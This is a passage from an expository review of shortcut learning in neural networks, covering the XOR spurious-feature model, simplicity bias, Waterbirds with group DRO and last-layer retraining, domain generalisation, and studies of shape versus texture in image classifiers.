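The calculation above takes both cues as given, but a real network has to build its own features. LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed a network that does this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026). Each example is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). The third number is the spurious feature, which usually equals the label. The rest are random.

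| First number | Second number | Label | Third number, usually |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them to use them. It can instead copy the third number, which equals the label in most examples (the majority group) and is the opposite in the rest (the minority group).

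The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit (a ReLU unit) computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The network's output is a weighted average of these values. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, trains both layers together on the logistic loss.

In a very short opening phase, each unit's weight on the third number comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight. This weight then grows exponentially. The part of the network that computes XOR also grows, but it starts with a much smaller boost and falls far behind. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the margins on the majority group are already large, the spurious feature grows more slowly, and the XOR feature hardly grows.

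As d increases, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority group and zero on the minority group, even though the training data contains enough examples for the network to learn XOR if the third number were absent.

The proof requires the minority group's share of the data to shrink towards zero as d increases. With a fixed share, the result can be different. Suppose the minority group makes up 10 per cent of the examples, and the network uses only the third number. When the margin is 2.2 on the majority group, it is −2.2 on the minority group, and the formula above gives strengths of 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The two groups then push the spurious feature equally hard in opposite directions (0.9 × 0.1 against 0.1 × 0.9), so it stops growing. But both groups still push towards XOR, so the network can go on learning it.

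In LaBonte and Muthukumar's idealised model of a single unit, the XOR feature grows about four times as fast with 10 per cent exceptions as with 1 per cent. In their simulations, the network eventually classified both groups correctly when there were enough exceptions. Some units learned XOR while others kept the spurious feature. This fits evidence that image networks can encode a core feature and still make little use of it.

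In Shah and colleagues' artificial data, about 5 per cent of examples also contradicted the easy number, yet the networks never learned the hard numbers. They got up to 99.9 per cent of the training examples right but only about 95 per cent of new ones, so they had evidently memorised many of the exceptions. Once a network has memorised an exception, its margin on that example is large too, and the example no longer provides a training signal. LaBonte and Muthukumar draw new examples for every batch, so their networks cannot memorise exceptions. A few exceptions in a real, fixed dataset may therefore help less than their analysis suggests.

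### Predictive cues and available cues

A network might rely on a cue because it usually predicts the right answer or because it is easy to extract. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties predictivity and availability, and point out that the measure of feature strength in *Gradient Starvation* combines them.

They generated data with a core cue that was right 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut cue that was right less often but stronger in the input. Even the statistically best classifier may use the shortcut cue somewhat, so they counted a network as biased only if it relied on that cue more than the best classifier would. When the shortcut cue was right 85 per cent of the time and 64 times as strong as the core cue, the networks were biased towards it. The bias increased with the number of layers, so a bigger network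 can make the problem worse.

In another test, the images contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape indicated the class. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less well. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than objects do, which may be one reason networks rely on backgrounds. A similar argument may apply to networks' preference for texture over shape. The hospital cue in the pneumonia X-rays was also large, since most patches of an image were enough to reveal it.

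Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for two-layer ReLU networks. Let a be the strength of a cue and Φ(μ) the probability that it is right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so that μ rises with the cue's predictivity. The network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger value of a·μ. A cue that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that is right 60 per cent of the time has a μ of 0.25. The less predictive cue therefore has more influence if it is more than about five times as strong.

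The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the researchers' measure of sensitivity. The derivation is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Linear networks had little bias in these experiments because each cue was sometimes wrong, and the errors kept producing a gradient until the model reached the best combination of the two. This result is consistent with the calculation above, in which both cues were always right, so the margin could grow on every example.

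Predictivity and availability are hard to separate outside such experiments. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied how well a shortcut predicted the label and found that the shortcut's measured availability rose with its predictivity.

### The benefits of simplicity bias

Researchers also credit simplicity bias with making networks generalise at all. A large network can fit even random labels, so many of the rules that fit a training set fail on new examples, and training needs some bias against them. *Gradient Starvation* suggests that ignoring weaker features protects a network from overfitting when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work in which strengthening the bias improved performance on image tasks.

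*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is more cautious about this. Classical learning theory proves a link between simplicity and generalisation, but the proof concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models. The newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, for which there is no such proof.

A small detail of the data can determine whether the bias helps. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compared SGD with Muon, an optimiser that learns different features at more even rates, on digits with an added pixel as a spurious feature. SGD did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

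Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when the bias will help. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule p and N examples, the length to minimise is

L(p) + N·D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label needed because its predictions are imperfect. Suppose, for example, that a background rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and costs 0.3 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 10,000 bits and costs 0.05. The background rule gives the shorter description up to 36,000 examples, and the shape rule does so beyond that.

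More data can also make a network less robust. A still more complex rule might identify the camera or hospital behind each image and use whatever correlations hold there. With enough data, this rule would give the shortest description, but it could fail at a new site. Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on digits that had a colour and a small watermark specific to their environment. As the theory predicted, more data shifted the networks from relying on colour to relying on shape under some conditions, and from shape to watermarks under others.

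A larger dataset can rule out a crude shortcut, but it also gives a network more chances to learn the peculiarities of each source. If a system will be used at new sites, it is safer to collect data from more places than to collect more data from the same ones.

### What counts as simple

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible using that feature alone. This keeps the explanation from being circular, as it would be if "simple" just meant whatever networks learn first. The easy feature in their artificial data needs one piece, and a feature with seven alternating bands needs six. But nobody has counted the pieces needed to tell a car from a truck, so the definition applies to the stacked images only by analogy.

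Any rule has a description length, but that length depends on the learner, because a rule takes fewer bits to describe if the learner has suitable assumptions built in. A measure that includes those assumptions can predict what a particular network will do, but it does not show that one rule is simpler for every learner.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) defines a shortcut by the errors a network makes on pairs of examples that match on one feature and differ on another. This is a reasonable way to measure how much a network relies on a shortcut, but it cannot explain why, because the definition already uses the network's behaviour. The paper's experiments show that the first feature learned need not remain dominant. On coloured digits, the network learned the colour quickly, but the digit category later became dominant.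 Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on colour, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

The most convincing tests measure or set the ease of a cue before training on the combined task. Hermann and colleagues set the strength of each cue themselves. They also cite an earlier study by Hermann and Lampinen, in which networks usually favoured whichever of two equally predictive features a linear classifier could more easily read out of the untrained network. The explanation is not circular, because these predictions could have failed. But "easy" here means easy for a particular kind of network, and a person might rank the same cues differently.

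### From artificial images to real ones

Most of this evidence comes from artificial data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use partly artificial images because a feature has no general and rigorous definition. The stacked images are also an extreme case, because the digit always predicts the correct label in training. The experiment therefore does not show that networks ignore every harder cue in ordinary photographs.

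Experiments on more realistic images provide some evidence that availability matters. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) examined tasks in which texture distinguishes the classes. Some networks learned from a few low-frequency components (broad variations across the image), even though the many high-frequency components (fine detail) predicted the labels better. Hermann and colleagues found that shrinking the background or removing its colour helped networks recognise birds in misleading surroundings.

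A variant of the penalty from *Gradient Starvation* also worked on photographs of celebrities. The task was to tell blond from dark hair, and blond men made up less than 1 per cent of the training images. The variant raised worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the network does worst) from 40 to 83 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 95 to 92 per cent. This supports the mechanism, although the variant had four settings to tune.

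Easy examples can cause problems even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group than another in a balanced dataset, just because the first group's examples are more complex for it.

A repair that works on the stacked images may not work elsewhere. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) describes training networks in successive rounds with a restricted form of gradient descent. Networks from later rounds extracted more information from the photographs. But in a separate out-of-distribution test on images, combining networks trained this way worked no better than combining ordinary ones. Another method, which encourages networks to represent examples differently from one another, improved the image results, but Yunis found no version of it that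 helped in language modelling.

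## Waterbirds: measuring and repairing reliance on the background

Digits stacked on photographs don't resemble the images a working system would encounter. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a more realistic test called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs from a collection that marks each bird's outline, then pasted them onto photographs of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl) from landbirds. In the training set, 95 per cent of each kind are on the matching background.

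| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |

In the test set, half the pictures of each kind of bird have a land background and half have a water background, which gives enough unusual pictures to measure accuracy on each of the four groups properly. The reported average is weighted by each group's share of the training set, so it estimates the network's accuracy on held-out pictures with the same mix as the training set.

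A 50-layer image network, pretrained on ImageNet and then trained in the ordinary way, had an average accuracy of 97.3 per cent but an accuracy of only 60.0 per cent in its worst group. The average can stay high because the rare groups have little effect on it. Misclassifying 40 per cent of the waterbirds on land would lower average accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied the share of birds on the unusual background while keeping the number of training images fixed. They tested an 18-layer network on the same waterbirds pasted onto both backgrounds, so any difference between the last two columns below comes from the background alone.

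| Training birds on the unusual background | Waterbirds on water, correct | Waterbirds on land, correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 94% | 22% |

### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. If L_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, n_g the number of images in that group and n the total, this is the same as minimising

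Σ_g (n_g/n) · L_g(θ)

so waterbirds on land get a weight of 0.012. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest of the group losses instead:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

A network with a small loss on its worst group does well on any mixture of the four groups, because its loss on a mixture cannot exceed that loss.

In practice, Sagawa and colleagues give each group a weight q_g and change the weights gradually, which made training more stable than switching abruptly to whichever group is worst. Each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(η·L_g), where η is a step size and L_g is the group's loss, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The network then takes a gradient step on the weighted loss Σ_g q_g·L_g.

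Here is one update with invented losses, equal starting weights of 0.25 and a step size of 0.5. It uses each group's average loss over all its examples, whereas the published algorithm estimates the losses from random examples.

| Group | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight | Weight in ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0.1 | 1.051 | 0.171 | 0.730 |
| Landbird on water | 0.5 | 1.284 | 0.208 | 0.038 |
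| Waterbird on land | 2.0 | 2.718 | 0.441 | 0.012 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.2 | 1.105 | 0.179 | 0.220 |

The average loss in ordinary training would be 0.16, which looks fine, although one group has a loss of 2.0. The update gives that group about 38 times the weight it has in ordinary training. Its loss should then fall, and the weight shifts to whichever group has the highest loss next.

### Why group DRO needed strong regularisation

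With standard settings, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds only to 76.9 per cent. It did not help on the celebrity hair-colour task from the previous section, where worst-group accuracy was 41.1 per cent with either method. The networks were large enough to memorise the training images, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, so it has little left to reduce once the training loss is close to zero in every group.

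The remedy was regularisation, which means any measure that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The researchers tried a penalty on large weights, which for Waterbirds was 10,000 times stronger than usual. Separately, they tried stopping training after a single pass through the data.

| Waterbirds test accuracy | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
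|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Single pass | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularisation alone greatly lowers accuracy on the worst group. A network that cannot memorise every image will get some wrong, and ordinary training puts most of those errors in the rare groups because they add least to the average loss. Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst group instead, so the network has to learn a rule that works for all four groups.

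Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training images in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for a group of 3,498. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

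Sampling the four groups equally often is simpler than group DRO and did nearly as well on Waterbirds. After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 63.7 per cent with ordinary training, 88.0 with equal sampling, and 91.4 with group DRO. Most of the gain on this dataset therefore comes from giving the rare groups more weight. But on a language task where group DRO helped, equal sampling did slightly worse than ordinary training.

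### Refitting only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, whereas Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson changed only the last layer in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The earlier layers of an image network turn the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer computes a score for each label as a weighted sum of these features. The researchers trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then froze the earlier layers and replaced the last layer with a newly fitted one.

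They fitted the new layer on held-out images, keeping every image from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the others. They did this with ten random selections and averaged the weights. Because there were few images compared with features, they also used a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero.

Refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above group DRO's 91.4, but lowered average accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2. On the hair-colour task, it raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. The refit is ordinary logistic regression, so it takes minutes at most, even on very large datasets.

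A new last layer can only use features that the earlier layers already produce, so those layers must have encoded the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues also checked this by testing networks on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, birds on land and water | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each kind on each background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
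| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

A network that had never seen a waterbird on land still recognised birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. The network's score for a picture is roughly the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone. Suppose a duck adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3. The total is −1, so the network labels the picture "landbird". Against a plain grey background, only the duck's 2 points remain and the label is correct. Refitting the last layer amounts to shrinking the forest's 3 points. So the network had encoded the bird but gave more weight to the background, which is easier to learn.

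A low worst-group score does not prove that a network has learned a shortcut, because an unfamiliar background can also confuse a network that has not learned one. The network in the last row of the table trained on grey images, so it had no opportunity to link water with waterbirds, yet it got only 75.2 per cent in the worst group when tested with the scenes restored. The comparison by Le and colleagues is better evidence of a shortcut, because accuracy on the same birds moved in opposite directions on the two backgrounds as the exceptions became rarer.

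Another reservation is that these networks had already learned from ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird, so Waterbirds may not have taught them much about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues. When the images showed a digit above a coat or a dress, and the digit always matched the label, the network scored zero per cent in its worst group, but refitting its last layer let it classify the clothing accurately. With cars and trucks in place of clothing, refitting worked well only if the digit was wrong in at least a few training images. Otherwise the digit had apparently kept the network from learning much about the vehicles, the harder cue, so a new last layer had little to use.

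### What happens to the background features

Le and colleagues tested whether the new last layer works by ignoring the features that respond to the background. They examined individual neurons, the parts of the network that each compute one feature. For each neuron, they made a heatmap of the image regions that affected it most and measured what share of the highlighted area lay on the spurious feature, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

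On Waterbirds, refitting the last layer of an 18-layer network raised its worst-group accuracy from 46 to 82 per cent and set 52 per cent of the layer's weights to zero. But the average score of the neurons still in use fell only from 0.45 to 0.42. A vision transformer, a newer type of image network, improved from 66 to 86 per cent while its average score stayed at 0.14. The refitted layer evidently combined much the same mixture of features in a better way.

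The result was similar for photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured calibration patch appeared in nearly half the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. Refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 37 to 71 per cent but barely changed the average score, which went from 0.40 to 0.39. Switching off the neurons that focused most on the patch raised worst-group accuracy only to 40 per cent. A method that removes connections throughout the network raised it to 73 per cent and cut the average score to 0.18.

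Removing a cue completely can also reduce accuracy. When the researchers pruned the parts of the network that handled the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57 to 49 per cent, so those parts had also carried information about the disease.

These scores depend on heatmaps, which have the weaknesses described for X-rays, and each is an average over only 50 images, but they are consistent with the accuracy figures. Last-layer retraining changes how a network uses its background features but does not remove them, so refitting the layer later on skewed data could bring the shortcut back.

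### Who labels the groups?

Group DRO requires a background label for every training image. Last-layer retraining requires labels only for a smaller held-out set, but the Waterbirds held-out set is unusually favourable because Sagawa and colleagues deliberately balanced its backgrounds. It contains well over a hundred waterbirds on land, while the training set has 56. They warned that a real validation set (the held-out images used for choosing settings) would probably be as skewed as the training data, which would make tuning harder.

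Someone also has to suspect that the model relies on the background, though the guess need not be exact. In the hair-colour task, where the spurious feature is the person's sex, Sagawa and colleagues tried group DRO with lipstick as a stand-in, together with four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 per cent, compared with 86.7 for the correct groups and 37.8 for ordinary training. But lipstick is closely related to sex, and an unrelated guess would presumably have helped much less.

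Several methods try to find the neglected images without group labels. The best known, *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), trains a first network briefly and collects the training images it misclassifies. It then trains a second network on all the images, with the collected ones repeated many times. This works because a briefly trained network has learned the easy cue and little else. In the single-pass experiment above, ordinary training classified only 7.1 per cent of the worst group's training images correctly, so such a network's mistakes would include nearly all of that group.

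Across two image tasks and two language tasks, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points, closing 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. It lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. Liu and colleagues found that another method that needs no groups, which concentrates on whichever fraction of the training examples currently has the highest loss, did substantially worse. Other researchers have deliberately biased the first network, or clustered the training examples and treated each cluster as a group.

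Training twice still requires knowing the cue, because a validation set with group labels is needed to tune the method. Liu and colleagues found such a set essential for choosing how long to train the first network and how often to repeat its mistakes. The method avoids labelling the whole training set, which is useful when the cue is known and labels are expensive.

### Repairs with only eight exceptions

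Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods under much harsher conditions, using nine datasets other than Waterbirds. These included faces with a watermark that correlated with smiling, tissue samples whose colour correlated with the hospital, and microscope images of ovarian follicles. In eight of the nine, each rare group had only eight training images and two validation images.

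Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, they tested three methods based on explanations of the network's decisions. P-ClArC looks for the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue, and removes it. RR-ClArC finds the same direction and penalises the network for being sensitive to it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation uses an image generator to alter each picture until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks whether the right answer has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, for example, the altered picture is added to the training set with its original label, as an example where the shortcut fails.

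The figures below are averages over the nine datasets, with the correct group labels supplied to every method that uses them.

| Method | Mean of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 84.1% | 63.4% |

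The winning method generates its own exceptions, which is a large advantage when there are only eight real ones. It also had a very good teacher, a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on unbiased data. In practice the teacher would be a human expert, who would have to check several altered versions of every picture. Bender co-invented the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The method brought no improvement on one version of the tissue dataset, and the researchers could not work out why.

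The low average for last-layer retraining in the table mostly reflects tiny datasets that the network had memorised. To give every method the same data, the researchers refitted the layer on images that the network had already trained on, which Kirichenko and colleagues advise against. In most cases the network had memorised all 32 selected images, so there was almost no error left to learn from. On the follicle dataset, where 93 images per group were available and the network had not memorised them, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1 to 70.8 per cent, the best result of any method on that dataset.

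Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups automatically with spectral relevance analysis, which makes a heatmap for every image and clusters similar heatmaps. It gave usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It worked very well when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. On the smiling faces, though, only 20 per cent of the images it placed in one rare group had the watermark type it assigned them. For hair colour, it often clustered images by background colour instead of the person's sex, and in one set of tissue samples it clustered them by a black bar that covered part of some images.

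Those may have been real, unplanned shortcuts, which would make the method more useful than its score suggests. But automatic clustering almost never gave good labels, so the researchers had to draw the clusters by hand, and they already knew which cue they were looking for. Drawing them would have been harder for a hospital that did not know the cue.

Choosing between repaired networks was just as difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, its measured accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent. On the follicles, when the group labels came from the clustering, picking the network with the best validation score was hardly better than picking one at random.

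### New places instead of new proportions

Waterbirds tests a mild kind of distribution shift, because all four groups are present in training and only their proportions change. But in practice, a system often has to handle data from a group that was absent from training, such as a new hospital or a new camera site.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studied that harder case using seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, or different camera-trap sites. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained networks on all the domains but one and tested them on the one left out. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, including group DRO, and gave each method the same network designs and the same number of attempts to find good settings. In total they trained 45,900 networks.

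No specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out images from the training domains, ordinary training averaged 67.0 per cent accuracy, group DRO 65.5 and the best method 67.2. Ordinary training also beat the results earlier papers had published for their own methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts.

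This is consistent with the Waterbirds results, because group DRO protects against any mixture of the groups it trained on, and a sketch is not a mixture of photographs and cartoons. The gains on Waterbirds depended on someone knowing what would change and having examples of it.

The choice of settings can matter more than the choice of method. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation to learn relationships that hold in every environment. When settings were chosen using images from the test domain, it scored 70.2 per cent on coloured digits, against 58.5 for ordinary training. When they were chosen using only the training domains, it scored 51.8 against 52.0. Its advantage depended on advance information about the shift, which users of such a method usually lack.

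Another possible remedy is to broaden the training data, which can be as simple as adding examples of the new setting. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to build a classifier for cartoons would be to collect a small set of labelled cartoons.

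## Shape and texture: image networks compared with human viewers

In Waterbirds, the misleading cue was outside the bird. Cues within an object can also be separated, as in a sketch of a cat that keeps the outline but loses the fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether people and convolutional networks identify objects by shape or texture when the two disagree.

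### A cat with an elephant's skin

The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They also collected 48 pictures of textures. The elephant textures were patches of skin, and a bottle texture showed many bottles side by side. They kept only pictures that all four networks in the test classified correctly.

They then combined objects and textures by style transfer, which adjusts an image until a network's features for it match the layout of one picture and the surface statistics of another. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin.

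Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither cue. The networks classified the same images. Only answers that matched the shape or the texture counted towards the score:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

| Viewer | Shape share |
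|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

When the researchers told another ten people to ignore the shapes and name the textures, these people still often named the shape.

The researchers also tested silhouettes and line drawings, which remove texture, and people did better than the networks. But these pictures look unlike anything in ImageNet, so the networks might have failed for that reason alone. The cue-conflict images look more like photographs.

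### Training on restyled images

A network may learn texture because texture is enough to do well on ImageNet. One network that could only add up evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet pictures. To remove this shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label but most of the outline survived. Even after training on these pictures, the patch network had a top-five accuracy of 10.0 per cent on them.

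ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, had a shape share of 81 per cent after training on the restyled pictures, compared with 22 per cent after training on ordinary ones. The version trained on restyled pictures had the right label in its top five for 82.6 per cent of ordinary pictures, whereas the version trained on ordinary pictures did so for only 16.4 per cent of restyled ones. The same architecture can therefore learn to use either cue, depending on its training data.

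The retrained network did better on noise, low contrast and most other distortions, none of which it had seen in training, but worse on blurred pictures. The researchers attributed the improvement to its use of shape, but other results make that doubtful. On a benchmark of 15 kinds of image corruption, the network trained only on restyled pictures had an error score of 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7. Training on both restyled and ordinary pictures lowered the score to 69.3, so the variety of the pictures may have helped more than the preference for shape.

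Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found this pattern in networks trained on images with tiny changes designed to fool them. The stronger this training was, the more often the networks classified images by shape rather than texture, but the worse they did on randomly distorted images.

### Preferring a cue and needing it

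A forced-choice test shows which cue a network follows when two cues point to different labels, but not whether the network could label images correctly without that cue. Suppose two networks each score labels by adding up points, and in both, the best wrong label for an ordinary photograph of a cat gets 1 point.

| Network | Points from shape | Points from texture | Cat with elephant skin | Cat with its texture removed |
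|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | "Elephant", 3 to 2 | "Cat", 2 to 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | "Elephant", 3 to 0.5 | Wrong, 0.5 to 1 |

Both networks have a shape share of zero, but only B needs texture to recognise a cat. Removing the texture reveals this difference, but not that A follows a misleading texture. The networks trained on Waterbirds resembled A, because they recognised birds on plain grey but often followed the background when it did not match the bird.

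In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) tested what information networks need to classify images by suppressing one kind at a time in 800 ImageNet photographs. They smoothed away fine texture while keeping most edges, removed the colour, or cut the picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid mainly disrupts the overall shape, while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the shapes of parts. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered images. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of each viewer's accuracy on the original photographs.

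| Viewer | Texture smoothed | Colour removed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 99.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 92.4 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 94.9 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent bias towards texture and rely mostly on local shape, the form of an object's parts. They also criticise the cue-conflict images, because style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which strengthens the texture cue, and often carries over pieces of outline too. People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape, so Burgert and colleagues used written category names instead.

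Their comparison of cues is uneven. They measured that smoothing left about 52 per cent of the texture in a picture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape, so the larger drop in accuracy after shuffling may partly reflect the harsher treatment. Comparing viewers on the same manipulation is safer. When texture was smoothed, the basic ResNet-50 lost about 20 per cent of its accuracy, while people lost 2 per cent. People also lost very little accuracy after the 3 × 3 shuffle, so their strong preference for shape in the cue-conflict test does not mean that they need an intact outline.

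The two groups also use "texture" differently. In the 2018 experiment, a crowd of bottles counted as a texture, although each bottle has a local shape. Both sets of results fit a network that relies more on small details than on their arrangement. Burgert and colleagues refute the stronger idea that such networks can hardly use shape, or that their design forces them to use texture. They also found that reliance on cues varies with the task. Networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, which is reasonable when the categories include fields and residential areas.

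Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that the shape share ignores how often a network recognises either cue. A network that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures gets the same share as one that recognises 80 and 20 per cent. The problem arises in practice, because convolutional networks that could give any ImageNet label named the shape in an average of only 4 per cent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 per cent.

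Their replacement test presents shape and texture in separate images. It scores a network by the position of the right label in its ranking, giving 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third and so on. A texture preference of 0.5 means the network does equally well with both cues. ResNet-50 scored 0.49 on the new test, compared with 0.77 on the old images. Results on the new test also suggest that training against tiny, calculated changes does not increase a network's use of shape, which would explain why the high shape share of such networks did not make them generally robust.

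The score of 0.49 doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. Kim and colleagues chose ten categories that are easy to recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that are easy to recognise by texture, such as strawberries, and this choice may partly explain the fairly even result. The test also no longer puts shape and texture in conflict, so it cannot show which would have more influence if they did conflict.

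### Larger networks and human errors

By 2021, networks had largely caught up with people in accuracy on distorted pictures. Geirhos and colleagues compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and pictures with added noise or reduced contrast. The best networks matched or beat people on most of the sets. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard designs trained on 14 million to 940 million images did much better than those trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million. People saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so they might have done better with more time.

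Equal accuracy does not imply the same mistakes. To compare mistakes, the researchers counted how often two viewers were both right or both wrong about the same image, then corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two viewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of images. If they instead agree on 84 per cent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means no agreement beyond chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

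On 12 of the 17 sets, the networks were more accurate than people, but the more robust networks did not make more human-like errors. On the other five (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue conflicts and blurred pictures), the networks' errors became more human-like as their accuracy rose.

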